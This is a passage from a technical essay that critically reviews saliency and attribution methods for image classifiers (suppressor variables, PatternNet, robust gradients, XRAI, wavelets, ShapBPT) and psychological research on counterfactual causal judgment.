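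Among the established methods, Blur IG scores best on insertion and deletion for all six networks. But the tests remove pixels by blurring them, and Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this may favour a method whose path consists of blurred images. The same concern applies to the 2016 ablation test, where both the baseline and the deleted pixels were black. SmoothGrad has no baseline, yet it does about as well as FRInGe on insertion.

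The 2026 comparison's results for IG² are hard to reconcile with those of its inventors, Zhuo and Ge. In their ImageNet experiment, IG² scored 0.656 on insertion and integrated gradients scored 0.476. In the 2026 comparison, IG² did worse than integrated gradients on insertion for every network. The two studies used different images and settings, and the published figures are not enough to tell which difference matters. The advantage of counterfactual baselines for integration therefore remains unproven.

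FRInGe's path may stop before the prediction becomes uniform, and completeness then holds only for the picture it reached. Its maps were also less stable than those of integrated gradients on four of the six networks. Another problem is that a network can give a uniform prediction for a picture that is full of content, since small, invisible changes can produce almost any prediction, as in the 2017 warning about the elephant and the microscope. Martino and Tschiatschek try to prevent this with two penalties, one on rough pictures and one on rough changes. Without the penalties, FRInGe scored 0.403 on insertion for ResNet-50, and it fell below ordinary integrated gradients on all six networks. The neutral prediction alone therefore doesn't account for FRInGe's improvement, much of which depends on the penalties and their built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels should change together.

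## Correlated pixels and the structure of images

Unlike FRInGe's penalties, the gradient doesn't account for how neighbouring pixels tend to change together. Each derivative describes a change to one pixel with all the others fixed, but real images almost never differ by a single pixel. When a cloud covers the sun or a dog turns its head, thousands of pixels change at once.

For two neighbouring pixels, it is easy to see what the derivative mixes together. Brightening pixel 1 alone is the same as brightening both pixels by half a step, then brightening pixel 1 and darkening pixel 2 by another half step. So

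∂S/∂x₁ = ½ · (effect of brightening both) + ½ · (effect of brightening 1 and darkening 2)

In photographs, correlated pixels change together much more often than they change in opposite directions. If two pixels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of their sum is about six times that of their difference. The derivative gives both kinds of change the same weight.

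In the earlier example, S = ½(x₁ + x₂) + 10(x₁ − x₂), brightening both pixels by one unit raises the score by 1, while brightening x₁ and darkening x₂ by one unit raises it by 20. The derivatives, 10.5 and −9.5, therefore mostly reflect the second change, which is rare in photographs. The gradient still predicts the effect of the common change correctly, since 10.5 − 9.5 = 1. But someone looking at a heatmap sees two bright pixels and can't do that sum by eye, especially if the map shows absolute values.

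### A useful pixel with no information about the class

Correlation can also lead a classifier to rely on a pixel that carries no information about the class. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse an example that goes back to work by Haufe and colleagues in 2014. Let the class z be 1 or −1, and let

x₁ = z + n
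x₂ = n

We can think of pixel 1 as part of the object, pixel 2 as part of the background and n as the lighting, which affects both. The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which removes the lighting.

| Class z | Lighting n | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

If n follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a classifier that uses only pixel 1 is right 84% of the time. A classifier that uses only pixel 2 can do no better than chance, but one that uses both pixels is always right. Its weights are (1, −1), so a saliency map of absolute values shows the two pixels as equally bright.

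The lighting is a distractor, a part of the input that carries no information about the class but is mixed with the part that does. Statisticians call pixel 2 a suppressor variable because it helps suppress the distractor. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) suggest in *EXACT* that the same could happen in photographs, where a network might use background pixels to correct for brightness.

Wilming and colleagues generalise the example by letting the noise in the two pixels have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The weights of the best classifier then have the ratio

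w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

Pixel 2 gets zero weight only if the noise is uncorrelated. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, pixel 2's weight is 2.4 times as large as pixel 1's, so keeping only the highest scores would keep the wrong pixel.

Wilming and colleagues then worked out what common explanation methods do with this classifier. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give pixel 2 a nonzero score, and a counterfactual explanation changes it. For integrated gradients, the score is the weight times the distance from the baseline, so the first picture in the table gets 1.4 and −0.4 with a baseline of zero. (The paper prints a formula with squared pixel values, which can't be right for a linear classifier, but its conclusion holds.)

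Pixel 2 also counts as important in deletion tests. Setting it to zero leaves a score of z + n, which gives the wrong class for 16% of pictures. So a method that gave pixel 2 an attribution of zero would do worse on such a test.

### Is the score wrong?

Wilming and colleagues regard the nonzero score as a mistake. By their definition, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the class. They argue that people assume a highlighted feature has such an association. A pathologist might look for familiar signs of disease in highlighted tissue that is unrelated to the disease.

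One could reply that the score describes the model correctly, because the classifier does use pixel 2. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) criticizes gradient maps, but its distinction between weights and signal supports this reply. The weights describe how the model extracts the signal, which is the part of the picture that varies with the class. A gradient map shows the weights, but people often read it as showing the signal.

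For someone debugging the classifier, the reply is correct. If a lamp in the background raised x₂ by 3 without affecting x₁, the score would be z − 3 and the classifier would put every picture in class −1. A map that left out pixel 2 would not show this weakness. The pathologist wants to learn about the disease and so needs the signal.

Wilming and colleagues' definition also misses pixels that matter only in combination. Suppose two pixels are each 1 or −1 at random and the class is their product. Neither pixel alone is associated with the class, so neither would count as important, although together they determine it. *EXACT*, which shares several authors with the 2023 paper, includes a task much like this. Two block shapes each appear lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. The benchmark counts the pixels of both shapes as important, contrary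 to the definition. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that more complex problems need other definitions.

*EXACT* combines several image sets in which the designers know which pixels carry the class. In one, the shapes lie on smoothed noise, so background pixels correlate with pixels of the shape. Another adds artificial lesions to brain scans from healthy adults. Clark and colleagues report that explanation methods highlight suppressors in such images and can score worse than an edge detector. This scoring is fair for a user who wants to find the pixels that carry the class. But a method also loses points when it correctly shows that the network uses the background, so the benchmark can't show which methods are faithful to the model.

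### Patterns instead of weights

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear models. A weight describes how the output changes when a pixel changes. Their *pattern* describes how a pixel typically changes when the output does, which is the covariance of the two:

a_j = Cov(x_j, S) = Σ_k Cov(x_j, x_k) · w_k

Let v be the variance of the lighting. Pixel 1 gets (1 + v) − v = 1, and pixel 2 gets v − v = 0. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which is the signal.

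The correction needs the statistics of the training data as well as the model. It can also mark pixels that the classifier ignores. Suppose a third pixel always equals z but has zero weight in the classifier. Its covariance with the output is 1, so the pattern marks it as strongly as pixel 1, which violates the dummy axiom.

Kindermans and colleagues extended patterns to networks. They first point out that the weights depend strongly on the distractor. For the same signal, the best weights would be (1, −½) if the lighting affected pixel 2 twice as strongly as pixel 1, and (1, −2) if it affected pixel 2 half as strongly. Multiplying the weights by the pixel values doesn't remove the distractor's effect. The contributions in the table's first picture, 1.4 and −0.4, consist of (1, 0) from the signal and (0.4, −0.4) from the distractor. The distractor's part cancels in the total but stays visible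 in the map, and Kindermans and colleagues blame it for the noise in such maps.

Their method PatternNet estimates a pattern for every unit in the network from training pictures and runs backpropagation with these patterns in place of the weights. A companion method, PatternAttribution, uses the product of pattern and weight. In a linear model, this gives zero to both the suppressor and the pixel the classifier ignores. Because a ReLU passes on only positive values, both methods estimate the patterns from the inputs that turn a unit on.

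Kindermans and colleagues tested whether distractors matter in a real network, VGG16. They subtracted each unit's estimated signal from its input and measured how well a linear regression could still predict the unit's output from what was left. A good estimate should leave little information about the output. Estimates based on the weights worked somewhat in the first layer but were hardly better than random directions in the higher layers, while patterns did much better throughout. This suggests that distractors matter at most depths, though the comparison favours patterns because Kindermans and colleagues derived them from this same measure.

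A deletion test provides more independent evidence. The test replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches, and the prediction fell fastest with PatternAttribution. The simpler linear pattern solves the two-pixel example exactly, but it did worse than the weights and beat only a random order, so being correct for linear models is not enough for a method to do well on image classifiers.

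*SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) addresses correlation among a network's internal features rather than among pixels. The authors argue that when several features carry the same information, the gradient spreads over all of them. Their training procedure penalises this correlation and requires the prediction to stay the same when the 25% of pixels with the smallest gradients are masked. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 was 95.1% accurate, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Removing correlations without the rest of the procedure lowered accuracy to 81.4%.

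On handwritten digits, masking the highest-ranked pixels lowered accuracy faster for this network than for one trained with the masking requirement alone, so the decorrelation seems to help. However, the faster drop could also mean the network is more fragile. The paper reports no masking test on photographs, where correlated backgrounds are a much bigger problem.

### The data manifold

Correlation between pairs of pixels is part of a more general structure. Every colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. Almost all points in this space look like television static. The points that look like real photographs form a small subset called the data manifold, which researchers usually picture as a thin, curved surface.

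From any photograph, some directions lead to other realistic photographs, such as the same scene with more light or with the dog slightly further left. These directions make up the tangent space, the flat surface that fits the manifold best at that point, much as a flat map fits a small part of the Earth. A gradient splits into a part that lies in the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it:

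M = M_on + M_off

If the two pixels in the opening example were always equal, the manifold would be the line x₁ = x₂. The gradient (10.5, −9.5) would then split into (0.5, 0.5) along the manifold and (10, −10) off it. The off-manifold part would make up 99.8% of the gradient's squared length.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proved a theorem that connects this split to robustness. Let u be random noise of equal strength in all directions, and let u_off be its off-manifold part. As the noise becomes very small,

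‖M_off‖² / ‖M‖² = E[(S(x + u_off) − S(x))²] / E[(S(x + u) − S(x))²]

In words, a network's gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold if and only if off-manifold noise accounts for almost none of its response to noise. This is because tiny noise u of variance σ² changes the score by M·u, which has mean square σ²‖M‖². Off-manifold noise affects the score only through M_off, so it contributes σ²‖M_off‖², a fraction ‖M_off‖²/‖M‖² of the total.

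The theorem applies to any differentiable function, so it doesn't show which networks have this kind of robustness. Srinivas and colleagues address that question with an argument about training. All the training pictures lie on the manifold, so accuracy depends only on how the network behaves there. In the example with equal pixels, x₁ − x₂ is zero for every training picture. The factor of 10 therefore has no effect on accuracy, and ordinary training doesn't favor a smaller factor.

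Now suppose that training also penalises the size of the gradient. Because the two parts are perpendicular,

‖M‖² = ‖M_on‖² + ‖M_off‖²

Shrinking the on-manifold part makes it harder for the network to tell the classes apart, but shrinking the off-manifold part doesn't. The penalty should therefore remove mostly off-manifold sensitivity, even though it treats all directions equally. Srinivas and colleagues don't prove this for real networks, but their experiments support it.

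### Why robust models have cleaner maps

In the main experiment, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at many strengths. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. The estimated space had 128 dimensions, out of 3,072 for the whole picture. With little or no robust training, the networks responded more strongly to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise of the same size. Stronger training reduced the response to off-manifold noise but left the response to on-manifold noise about the same. With very strong training, the on-manifold response fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

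The networks in the middle range also had the most natural-looking gradients. To measure this, Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to estimate which change would make each picture more typical of real images, and compared that change with the classifier's gradient. The similarity rose with robustness and then declined. This is good evidence that robust gradients follow the structure of images, but it doesn't test whether the maps show what the network uses.

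Srinivas and colleagues also claim that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero on distractors. The lighting example contradicts this, since pixel 2 is independent of the class but has a weight of −1. Their proof treats a distractor's contribution as the same for every class, which requires the distractor to be independent of the class even when we know the rest of the picture. Pixel 2 doesn't meet this condition, because if x₁ is 0.5, then x₂ must be −0.5 in class 1 and 1.5 in class −1. This doesn't affect the theorem about noise.

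The off-manifold part of a gradient is not always noise, either. In the lighting example, the pictures of each class lie on a line with direction (1, 1). The best gradient, (1, −1), is perpendicular to both lines, so it is entirely off the manifold, and removing the off-manifold part would leave a blank map.

Robust training does reduce the weight of such distractors, for a reason that a small calculation makes clear. Suppose the lighting has a standard deviation of 1, and during training we add independent noise with standard deviation τ to both pixels. Using pixel 2 now removes the lighting but brings in pixel 2's own noise, so the best classifier uses it less:

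w₂ / w₁ = −1 / (1 + τ²)

| Added noise τ | Best weights | Accuracy without added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 100% |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 97.7% |
| 3 | (1, −0.1) | 86.7% |

The map becomes cleaner because the classifier has partly stopped correcting for the lighting, which also makes the classifier less accurate. The clean map correctly describes this changed classifier, but using it to explain the original one would be a mistake.

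This can't explain the two-block pictures of Shah and colleagues, in which only the robust networks' gradients left out the uninformative square. The square is the same in every picture, so it can't help cancel anything, and feature leakage remains the more likely cause. Shah and colleagues saw the same contrast with inputs of ten numbers, five of which could hold the signal. An ordinary network's gradient was spread equally over all five, but the gradient of a robust network with the same architecture singled out the one that held the signal.

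Nobody knows which pixels in a photograph should get the largest gradients, so Shah and colleagues tested the gradients by retraining. They trained one new network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images that kept only those with the smallest, setting all other pixels to zero. If the gradients rank pixels usefully, the first network should be more accurate. With gradients from ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the second network was more accurate whenever they kept less than 40% of the pixels. With gradients from robust ResNets, the first network was generally more accurate.

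This result isn't universal, since simpler ordinary networks passed the test on photographs of house numbers. Retraining measures how much information about the class the remaining pixels contain, and the new network may use information that the original one ignored. A poor result therefore doesn't show that the gradient misdescribes the original network.

### Smoother features and a study with 65 people

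*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first block of layers, the network blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the originals. This is meant to suppress rapid variation in the features before it reaches the gradient.

The study included 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each rated 60 gradient maps for small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, without knowing which network a map came from. For each map, they rated from 1 to 5 whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. At the end, they saw the three maps for the same picture side by side and chose the one they found easiest to understand.

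| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Sparsity of the map, CIFAR-10 (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability relative to output, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Rating for sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
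| Rating for trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The participants clearly preferred the robust networks' maps. They often described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy, and those from adversarial training alone as sharper but incomplete. Smoothing made the maps easier to understand but barely changed the trust ratings.

These ratings can't show that the preferred maps are more accurate. Each column describes a different network, so the scattered map may be just as correct about the ordinary network as the tidy map is about the robust one. The participants also didn't have to use the maps for anything, such as predicting how the network would classify a changed picture. People might also have given good ratings to the output of an edge detector. The trust ratings are a little worrying, because people placed more trust in the classifications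 of the less accurate networks.

The instability measure compares the change in the map to the change in the class scores. By this measure, the ordinary network's gradient maps were the most stable on all three data sets, and smoothing recovered only part of the stability lost through adversarial training. In a deletion-type test of faithfulness, smoothing made little difference on the two data sets from the user study but raised the gradient's score on Imagenette from 0.13 to 0.19.

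A task with a right answer would be more informative than ratings. For example, *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports that its maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

### Scoring regions instead of pixels

The remaining remedies don't change the network and score units larger than pixels. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map in the last convolutional layer, uses the averages as weights to add up the feature maps, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. In ResNet50, this layer has 7 by 7 positions for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A map with 49 values can't contain pixel-level noise or fine detail, and its smooth appearance comes from the enlargement.

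*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) sums integrated gradients over segments of the picture. A standard algorithm divides the picture into areas of similar colour at six settings, from fine to coarse, so the segments overlap. XRAI repeatedly adds the segment with the highest attribution per pixel to the selected area until the selection covers the picture, and it ranks the regions by the order in which they were added.

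The sums help because errors in neighbouring pixels often cancel. In the opening example, the scores of 10.5 and −9.5 add up to exactly the change in the output. Kapishnikov and colleagues tested integrated gradients on an artificial function of two pixels that peaks when both have the value 127. Changing either pixel lowers the output sharply, yet the method sometimes gave one of them a score of zero, although the sum of the two scores was always right. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, positive and negative scores for "cat" were mixed together everywhere, but their sum was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

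In the lighting example, the two pixels' scores add up to the right total only if both pixels belong to the same segment. A segmentation algorithm that follows colour boundaries tends to separate the object from the background, which would leave the suppressor with a score of its own.

To compare methods, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred each picture and then sharpened it region by region, in the order of the attributions. The table shows how well ResNet50's confidence recovered and, from a separate test, how well the maps matched objects that people had outlined.

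| Method | Recovery of confidence | Match with outlined objects |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.836 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.742 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.729 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.710 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | not reported |
| Random scores | 0.445 | not reported |

XRAI does far better on outlines but slightly worse than Grad-CAM on confidence, so its precise boundaries seem to reflect the objects in the picture more than what this network needs. Both methods have an advantage over pixel maps in the blurring test, because sharp patches contain recognisable shapes, unlike isolated sharp pixels. Adding up an edge detector's scores over the same segments would have been a better control, because it would show how much of XRAI's lead comes from the segments alone.

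A segment can also hide detail. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) uses XRAI to explain predictions about which parts of a phone screen look tappable, and warns that summaries by region may leave out important details. If only a dog's eyes matter but they share a segment with its forehead, XRAI will highlight both.

### Wavelets

A wavelet coefficient measures how strongly a simple pattern of a certain size is present at a certain place. The simplest wavelet transform replaces two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, with their average, a = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and half their difference, d = (x₁ − x₂)/2. This loses no information, because x₁ = a + d and x₂ = a − d. Repeating the step on the averages gives coefficients for larger areas.

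In these terms, the opening example becomes S = a + 20d. Its gradient is 1 for the average and 20 for the difference, so the strong sensitivity remains but now correctly appears as sensitivity to fine detail. Along the path from two black pixels to two white ones, the average rises from 0 to 1 and the difference stays at 0. Integrated gradients therefore gives 1 to the average and 0 to the difference, instead of the two large scores it gave to the pixels.

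The lighting example also becomes simpler, because x₁ − x₂ = 2d. The whole score is attributed to the difference between the pixels, and none to their average. This is a better description than either side of the earlier dispute could give, since the classifier responds to the contrast between object and background. One coefficient captures that contrast only because the example pairs the two pixels. If they were far apart, the contrast would be spread over many coefficients.

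*One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) takes gradients with respect to wavelet coefficients and adapts SmoothGrad and integrated gradients to them. It applies the same method to sound and three-dimensional data. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) instead masks parts of the wavelet transform and estimates how much of the variation in the output each part accounts for. It argues that highlighting an area of pixels doesn't show which feature there affects the model's output. A highlighted patch on a zebra could reflect its stripes or its outline, which have different scales. The wavelet map shows several scales at each place, so it takes more effort to read than a heatmap.

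### Regions that follow the picture

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, combine colour regions with Shapley values, the averages on which SHAP is based. The method first builds a tree. Starting from single pixels, it repeatedly merges two neighbouring regions, preferring pairs that are similar in colour, small and compact, until one region covers the picture. It then works down from the top. If v(A) is the output when only region A is visible and the rest is grey, the first region T₁ of a pair T₁ and T₂ gets

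½ [v(T₁) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(T₁ ∪ T₂) − v(T₂)]

where ∅ means that the whole picture is grey. The formula averages the effect of adding T₁ to an empty picture and of adding it to T₂. The method next splits whichever region has the highest value, and continues until it has used up a fixed number of runs of the network. Detail therefore appears only where the network responds strongly.

Across seven experiments, on models that included ResNet50 and two vision transformers, ShapBPT performed best overall on insertion and deletion tests and on overlap with object outlines. In a small preference study, 20 people each ranked four methods for four pictures. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of cases, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and a Shapley method with rectangular regions in 6%.

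The overlap scores are weak evidence about the network, because regions that follow colour boundaries will often match an object's outline whatever the network uses. One experiment avoids this objection by using an artificial model whose output is the share of the object that is visible, but finding the object is then the entire task, so the experiment mainly tests the segmentation. The insertion and deletion results are better evidence because they depend on how each network responds.

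For one of the transformers, every method except ShapBPT put a lot of weight on the background, and Rashid and colleagues count ShapBPT's focused maps as a success. They may be right, but the other methods' maps would also be scattered if the transformer really used the background, and a reader can't tell from the maps alone whether it did.

How much of the tidiness comes from the model depends on where a method gets its units:

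| Method | Unit | Source of the unit | What the map can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Position in the last convolutional layer | The network's architecture | Anything smaller than one position |
| XRAI | Segment of similar colour | The picture | Differences within a segment |
| Wavelet attributions | Pattern of a given size and place | A fixed formula | Little, but objects are split among many units |
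| ShapBPT | Branch of a tree of colour regions | The picture, with splits guided by the output | Differences within a region it never splits |

XRAI and ShapBPT use the network to score regions but take the regions' outlines from the image. A randomly initialised network would get the same candidate regions as a trained one, so the outlines are no evidence that the network recognised the object's shape. Scores for separate small regions are more informative. In a photograph of a Sussex spaniel, XRAI picked out both eyes and the snout before the rest of the dog, while Grad-CAM started at one eye and spread outwards. Colour boundaries don't determine XRAI's ranking of those parts, so it must reflect something in the network's response.

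## Do people explain by imagining the cause absent?

ShapBPT and integrated gradients both compare a picture with a version from which something is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues defend their baseline with a remark about how people assign blame. As an argument for explaining networks this way, the remark needs three premises:

1. People assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause.
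2. An explanation of a network's decision should have the same form.
3. A baseline input, such as a black image, can stand for the absence of the cause.

The paper never states the premise about what explanations should look like, and it cites no psychology for its claim about people. It also uses that claim to defend a pixel attribution, so counterfactual intuition alone isn't a reason to prefer altered pictures to heatmaps.

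Even integrated gradients only loosely matches the way people imagine a cause absent. A person who imagines one cause absent leaves everything else in place, but a black baseline removes every pixel at once. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients gave all the credit to x₁. But removing either feature alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, so someone who imagined each one absent in turn would credit both equally.

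### Lewis's account and its hard cases

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Roughly, an event C caused an event E if E would not have happened without C. Lewis judged whether this was so by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which C did not happen.

Courts use a similar rule, the but-for test, to consider what would have happened without the defendant's action. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, points out that courts also use a second test, in which they consider what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place. Legal reasoning therefore doesn't always involve comparing an action with its absence.

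The simple rule fails when an outcome has a backup. The standard examples involve Suzy and Billy, who throw stones at a bottle.

- Overdetermination: both stones hit the bottle at the same moment, and either would have been enough to shatter it. Without Suzy's throw the bottle would still have shattered, and the same is true of Billy's. By the simple rule neither throw was a cause.
- Preemption: Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's stone flies through the empty space a moment later. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so the rule doesn't count it as a cause, although it obviously was one.

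Lewis accounted for some cases of preemption by also counting C as a cause if a chain of dependences links it to E. Suppose Billy sees Suzy throw and puts his stone down. The shattering then depends on Suzy's stone being in the air, and that depends on her throw. But if Billy's stone is already flying, there is no such chain, because until the bottle breaks, his stone would break it if hers didn't. In 2000 Lewis proposed a different test: C is a cause if altering C would have altered E. If Suzy's stone had struck at a slightly different angle, the bottle would have shattered slightly differently.

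Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's repair represents the situation with equations. Let S and B be 1 if Suzy's or Billy's stone hits the bottle, and 0 if not. Then

shatters = S or B

When both stones hit, changing S to 0 makes no difference. But if B were 0, the shattering would depend on S. Halpern and Pearl count S as a cause because such a situation exists.

For preemption we need a second equation, because Billy's stone can hit only if Suzy's hasn't:

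B = (Billy throws) and not S

If we hold B at 0, its actual value, and remove Suzy's throw, S becomes 0 and the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The definition has to restrict which alternative situations count. Otherwise Billy's throw would qualify too, because whether the bottle broke would have depended on it if Suzy's stone had missed. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) write in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* that it has been hard to find a definition that matches people's intuitions across many cases.

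Under these repairs, a cause still makes a difference to its effect, but imagining a single absence is not always enough to reveal that difference.

### Colliding balls

Many psychologists have used written stories to test whether ordinary people explain an event by imagining its cause absent. But a story has to state what would have happened otherwise, which may prompt readers to make the comparison. Gerstenberg and colleagues instead used video clips in which two balls, A and B, collide, and ball B then either goes through a gate or misses it.

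In a preliminary study, 41 people watched 18 clips and judged whether ball B would have gone through the gate if ball A hadn't been there. Another 41 judged whether ball A had caused ball B to go through or prevented it. The two groups' average answers had a correlation of 0.96 across the clips. For example, if ball B was already heading for the gate when ball A nudged it, people gave ball A little credit for the result.

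The researchers explain this with what they call the counterfactual simulation model. It assumes that people run something like a physics engine in their heads, take out ball A and see where ball B goes:

P(A caused the outcome) = P(outcome would have differed | what happened, with A removed)

People can't be sure where ball B would have gone without ball A, so the model adds a small random error to ball B's direction at every step and repeats the simulation. If ball B misses in three simulations out of four, the model gives a 75% probability that ball A caused it to go through. In a later experiment, adding random error to an exact simulation raised its correlation with people's counterfactual judgments from 0.86 to 0.96.

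The correlation between the two groups could have another explanation, because the 18 clips also differed in what actually happened. *Process theories* of causation hold that a cause must transmit something, such as force, to its effect. One of them, Phillip Wolff's force dynamics model, explains simple cases without counterfactuals. For example, a fan might blow a toy boat into a cone in the water that the boat was not heading for. In Wolff's model, people say that the fan *caused* the boat to hit the cone because of how the forces on the boat combine.

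To test this, Gerstenberg and colleagues made pairs of clips in which the balls move identically. In one pair, ball A knocks ball B away from the gate in both clips. A brick would have blocked ball B anyway in one clip, but in the other the brick is elsewhere and ball B would have gone through the gate. Some pairs have the same objects in the same places and differ only in whether a teleport that would have carried ball B to the gate is switched on.

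The forces are identical within each pair, so a theory based only on forces predicts the same judgment for both clips. However, the 82 participants judged that ball A had prevented ball B from going through when the way was otherwise clear, but not when the brick would have stopped ball B. In an earlier experiment of this kind, the average prevention ratings for two matched clips were about 90 and 9.

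Everyone in the 82-person experiment answered both kinds of question, which may be a weakness. Half answered the counterfactual questions first and, after each answer, watched a replay without ball A, which might have taught them to make the comparison. The order of the questions may have affected the causal ratings slightly, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. Question order can't explain the results of the preliminary study, in which each group answered only one kind of question.

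### Where people look

Matching answers don't show that people imagine the alternative while judging a cause. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues looked for more direct evidence. They recruited 40 people and kept the 30 with the most complete eye-tracking data, ten in each of three groups. Everyone watched 18 clips twice. One group judged whether ball B would have gone through the gate without ball A, another judged whether ball A had caused or prevented the outcome, and the third judged only the outcome, such as whether ball B had gone through the middle of the gate.

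The researchers counted an eye movement as counterfactual if it ended close to the path ball B would have taken without ball A. They included only movements made before the collision, because ball A often followed nearly the same path afterwards.

| Question | Share of eye movements that were counterfactual |
|---|---|
| What would have happened without ball A? | 22% |
| Did ball A cause or prevent the outcome? | 23% |
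| How clearly did ball B hit or miss? | 6% |

People who judged a cause looked at the counterfactual path about as often as people asked to imagine it, although their question never mentioned an alternative. They looked there more often when the alternative outcome would have been close. Within the causal group, people who looked there more also gave judgments that fitted the simulation model better, with a correlation of 0.79. But with only ten people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95.

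The timing is a more serious difficulty. Before the collision, nothing has happened yet that could have gone differently, so strictly speaking these people were predicting where ball B would go if ball A weren't there. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that people who know which question is coming benefit from working out the alternative in advance. That is plausible, but it means the experiment doesn't show what people do when they hear of an event and only then wonder about its cause.

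In *Eye-tracking mental simulation during retrospective causal reasoning*, Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2022) doubted that eye movements while objects are in motion can distinguish counterfactual thinking from ordinary anticipation. Their 41 participants played a game in which they moved either a ball or a goalkeeper to the left or right. After watching the result, they looked at a blank screen and were prompted to remember what had happened, to imagine what would have happened if they had moved the other way, or to think about how their move had caused the result.

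When people who controlled the ball were thinking about causes, they looked more at places where the objects *would* have gone than when they were remembering. This time the event was over, so they can't have been anticipating it. However, the same people were also asked "What if?" on other trials, which may have encouraged them to think of alternatives. The alternative in this game was also a move in the other direction rather than no move at all.

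### Whether and how

Imagining a cause removed predicts people's judgments very well when there is only one candidate, but not when there are several, so Gerstenberg and colleagues added further comparisons to their model. A ball is a *whether-cause* if removing it would change whether the target goes through the gate. It is a *how-cause* if moving its starting position slightly would change exactly when or where the target goes through, and a *sufficient cause* if it would have made the difference in a scene without the other candidates.

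| Case | Candidate | Whether | How | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: a moving ball hits a resting ball, which hits the target | Moving ball | yes | yes | yes |
| The same chain | Resting ball | no | yes | no |
| Double prevention: one ball knocks away another that would have blocked the target | The ball that clears the way | yes | no | no |
| Overdetermination: two balls hit the target together | Either ball | no | yes | yes |
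| Preemption: one ball hits the target just before another would have | Earlier ball | no | yes | yes |
| The same preemption | Later ball | no | no | no |

In the chain, the target would have gone through the gate even without the resting ball, because the moving ball would have hit the target directly. People still gave the resting ball fairly high responsibility. In double prevention, the target would have missed the gate without the ball that cleared the way, but people gave that ball relatively little responsibility. Both judgments go against the simple but-for rule.

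The philosopher Ned Hall argued in 2004 that we have two concepts of causation. One is dependence, which the but-for rule captures, and the other is production, in which the cause brings about the effect through a process. The ball that clears the way shows dependence without production, and the resting ball in the chain shows the reverse.

Gerstenberg and colleagues think a single counterfactual framework can cover both, since the how-test also compares what happened with an imagined alternative. But the how-test imagines the candidate cause nudged, rather than absent as in Sundararajan and colleagues' remark. Gerstenberg also reports that the model doesn't fully explain preemption. People gave the earlier ball the highest possible ratings, although removing it wouldn't have changed whether the target went through.

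Older experiments give conflicting evidence about which concept matters more. Thomas Shultz concluded in 1982, from studies of adults and children in different cultures, that people look mainly for a mechanism and give little weight to cues such as timing. In a 2009 experiment by Chang, a toy train knocked down a house of cards after someone had either pushed the train or opened a gate in front of it. Only the push transmitted force to the cards, but people rated the two actions as equally causal. Their ratings depended instead on whether a second train on the other side would have knocked the cards down anyway.

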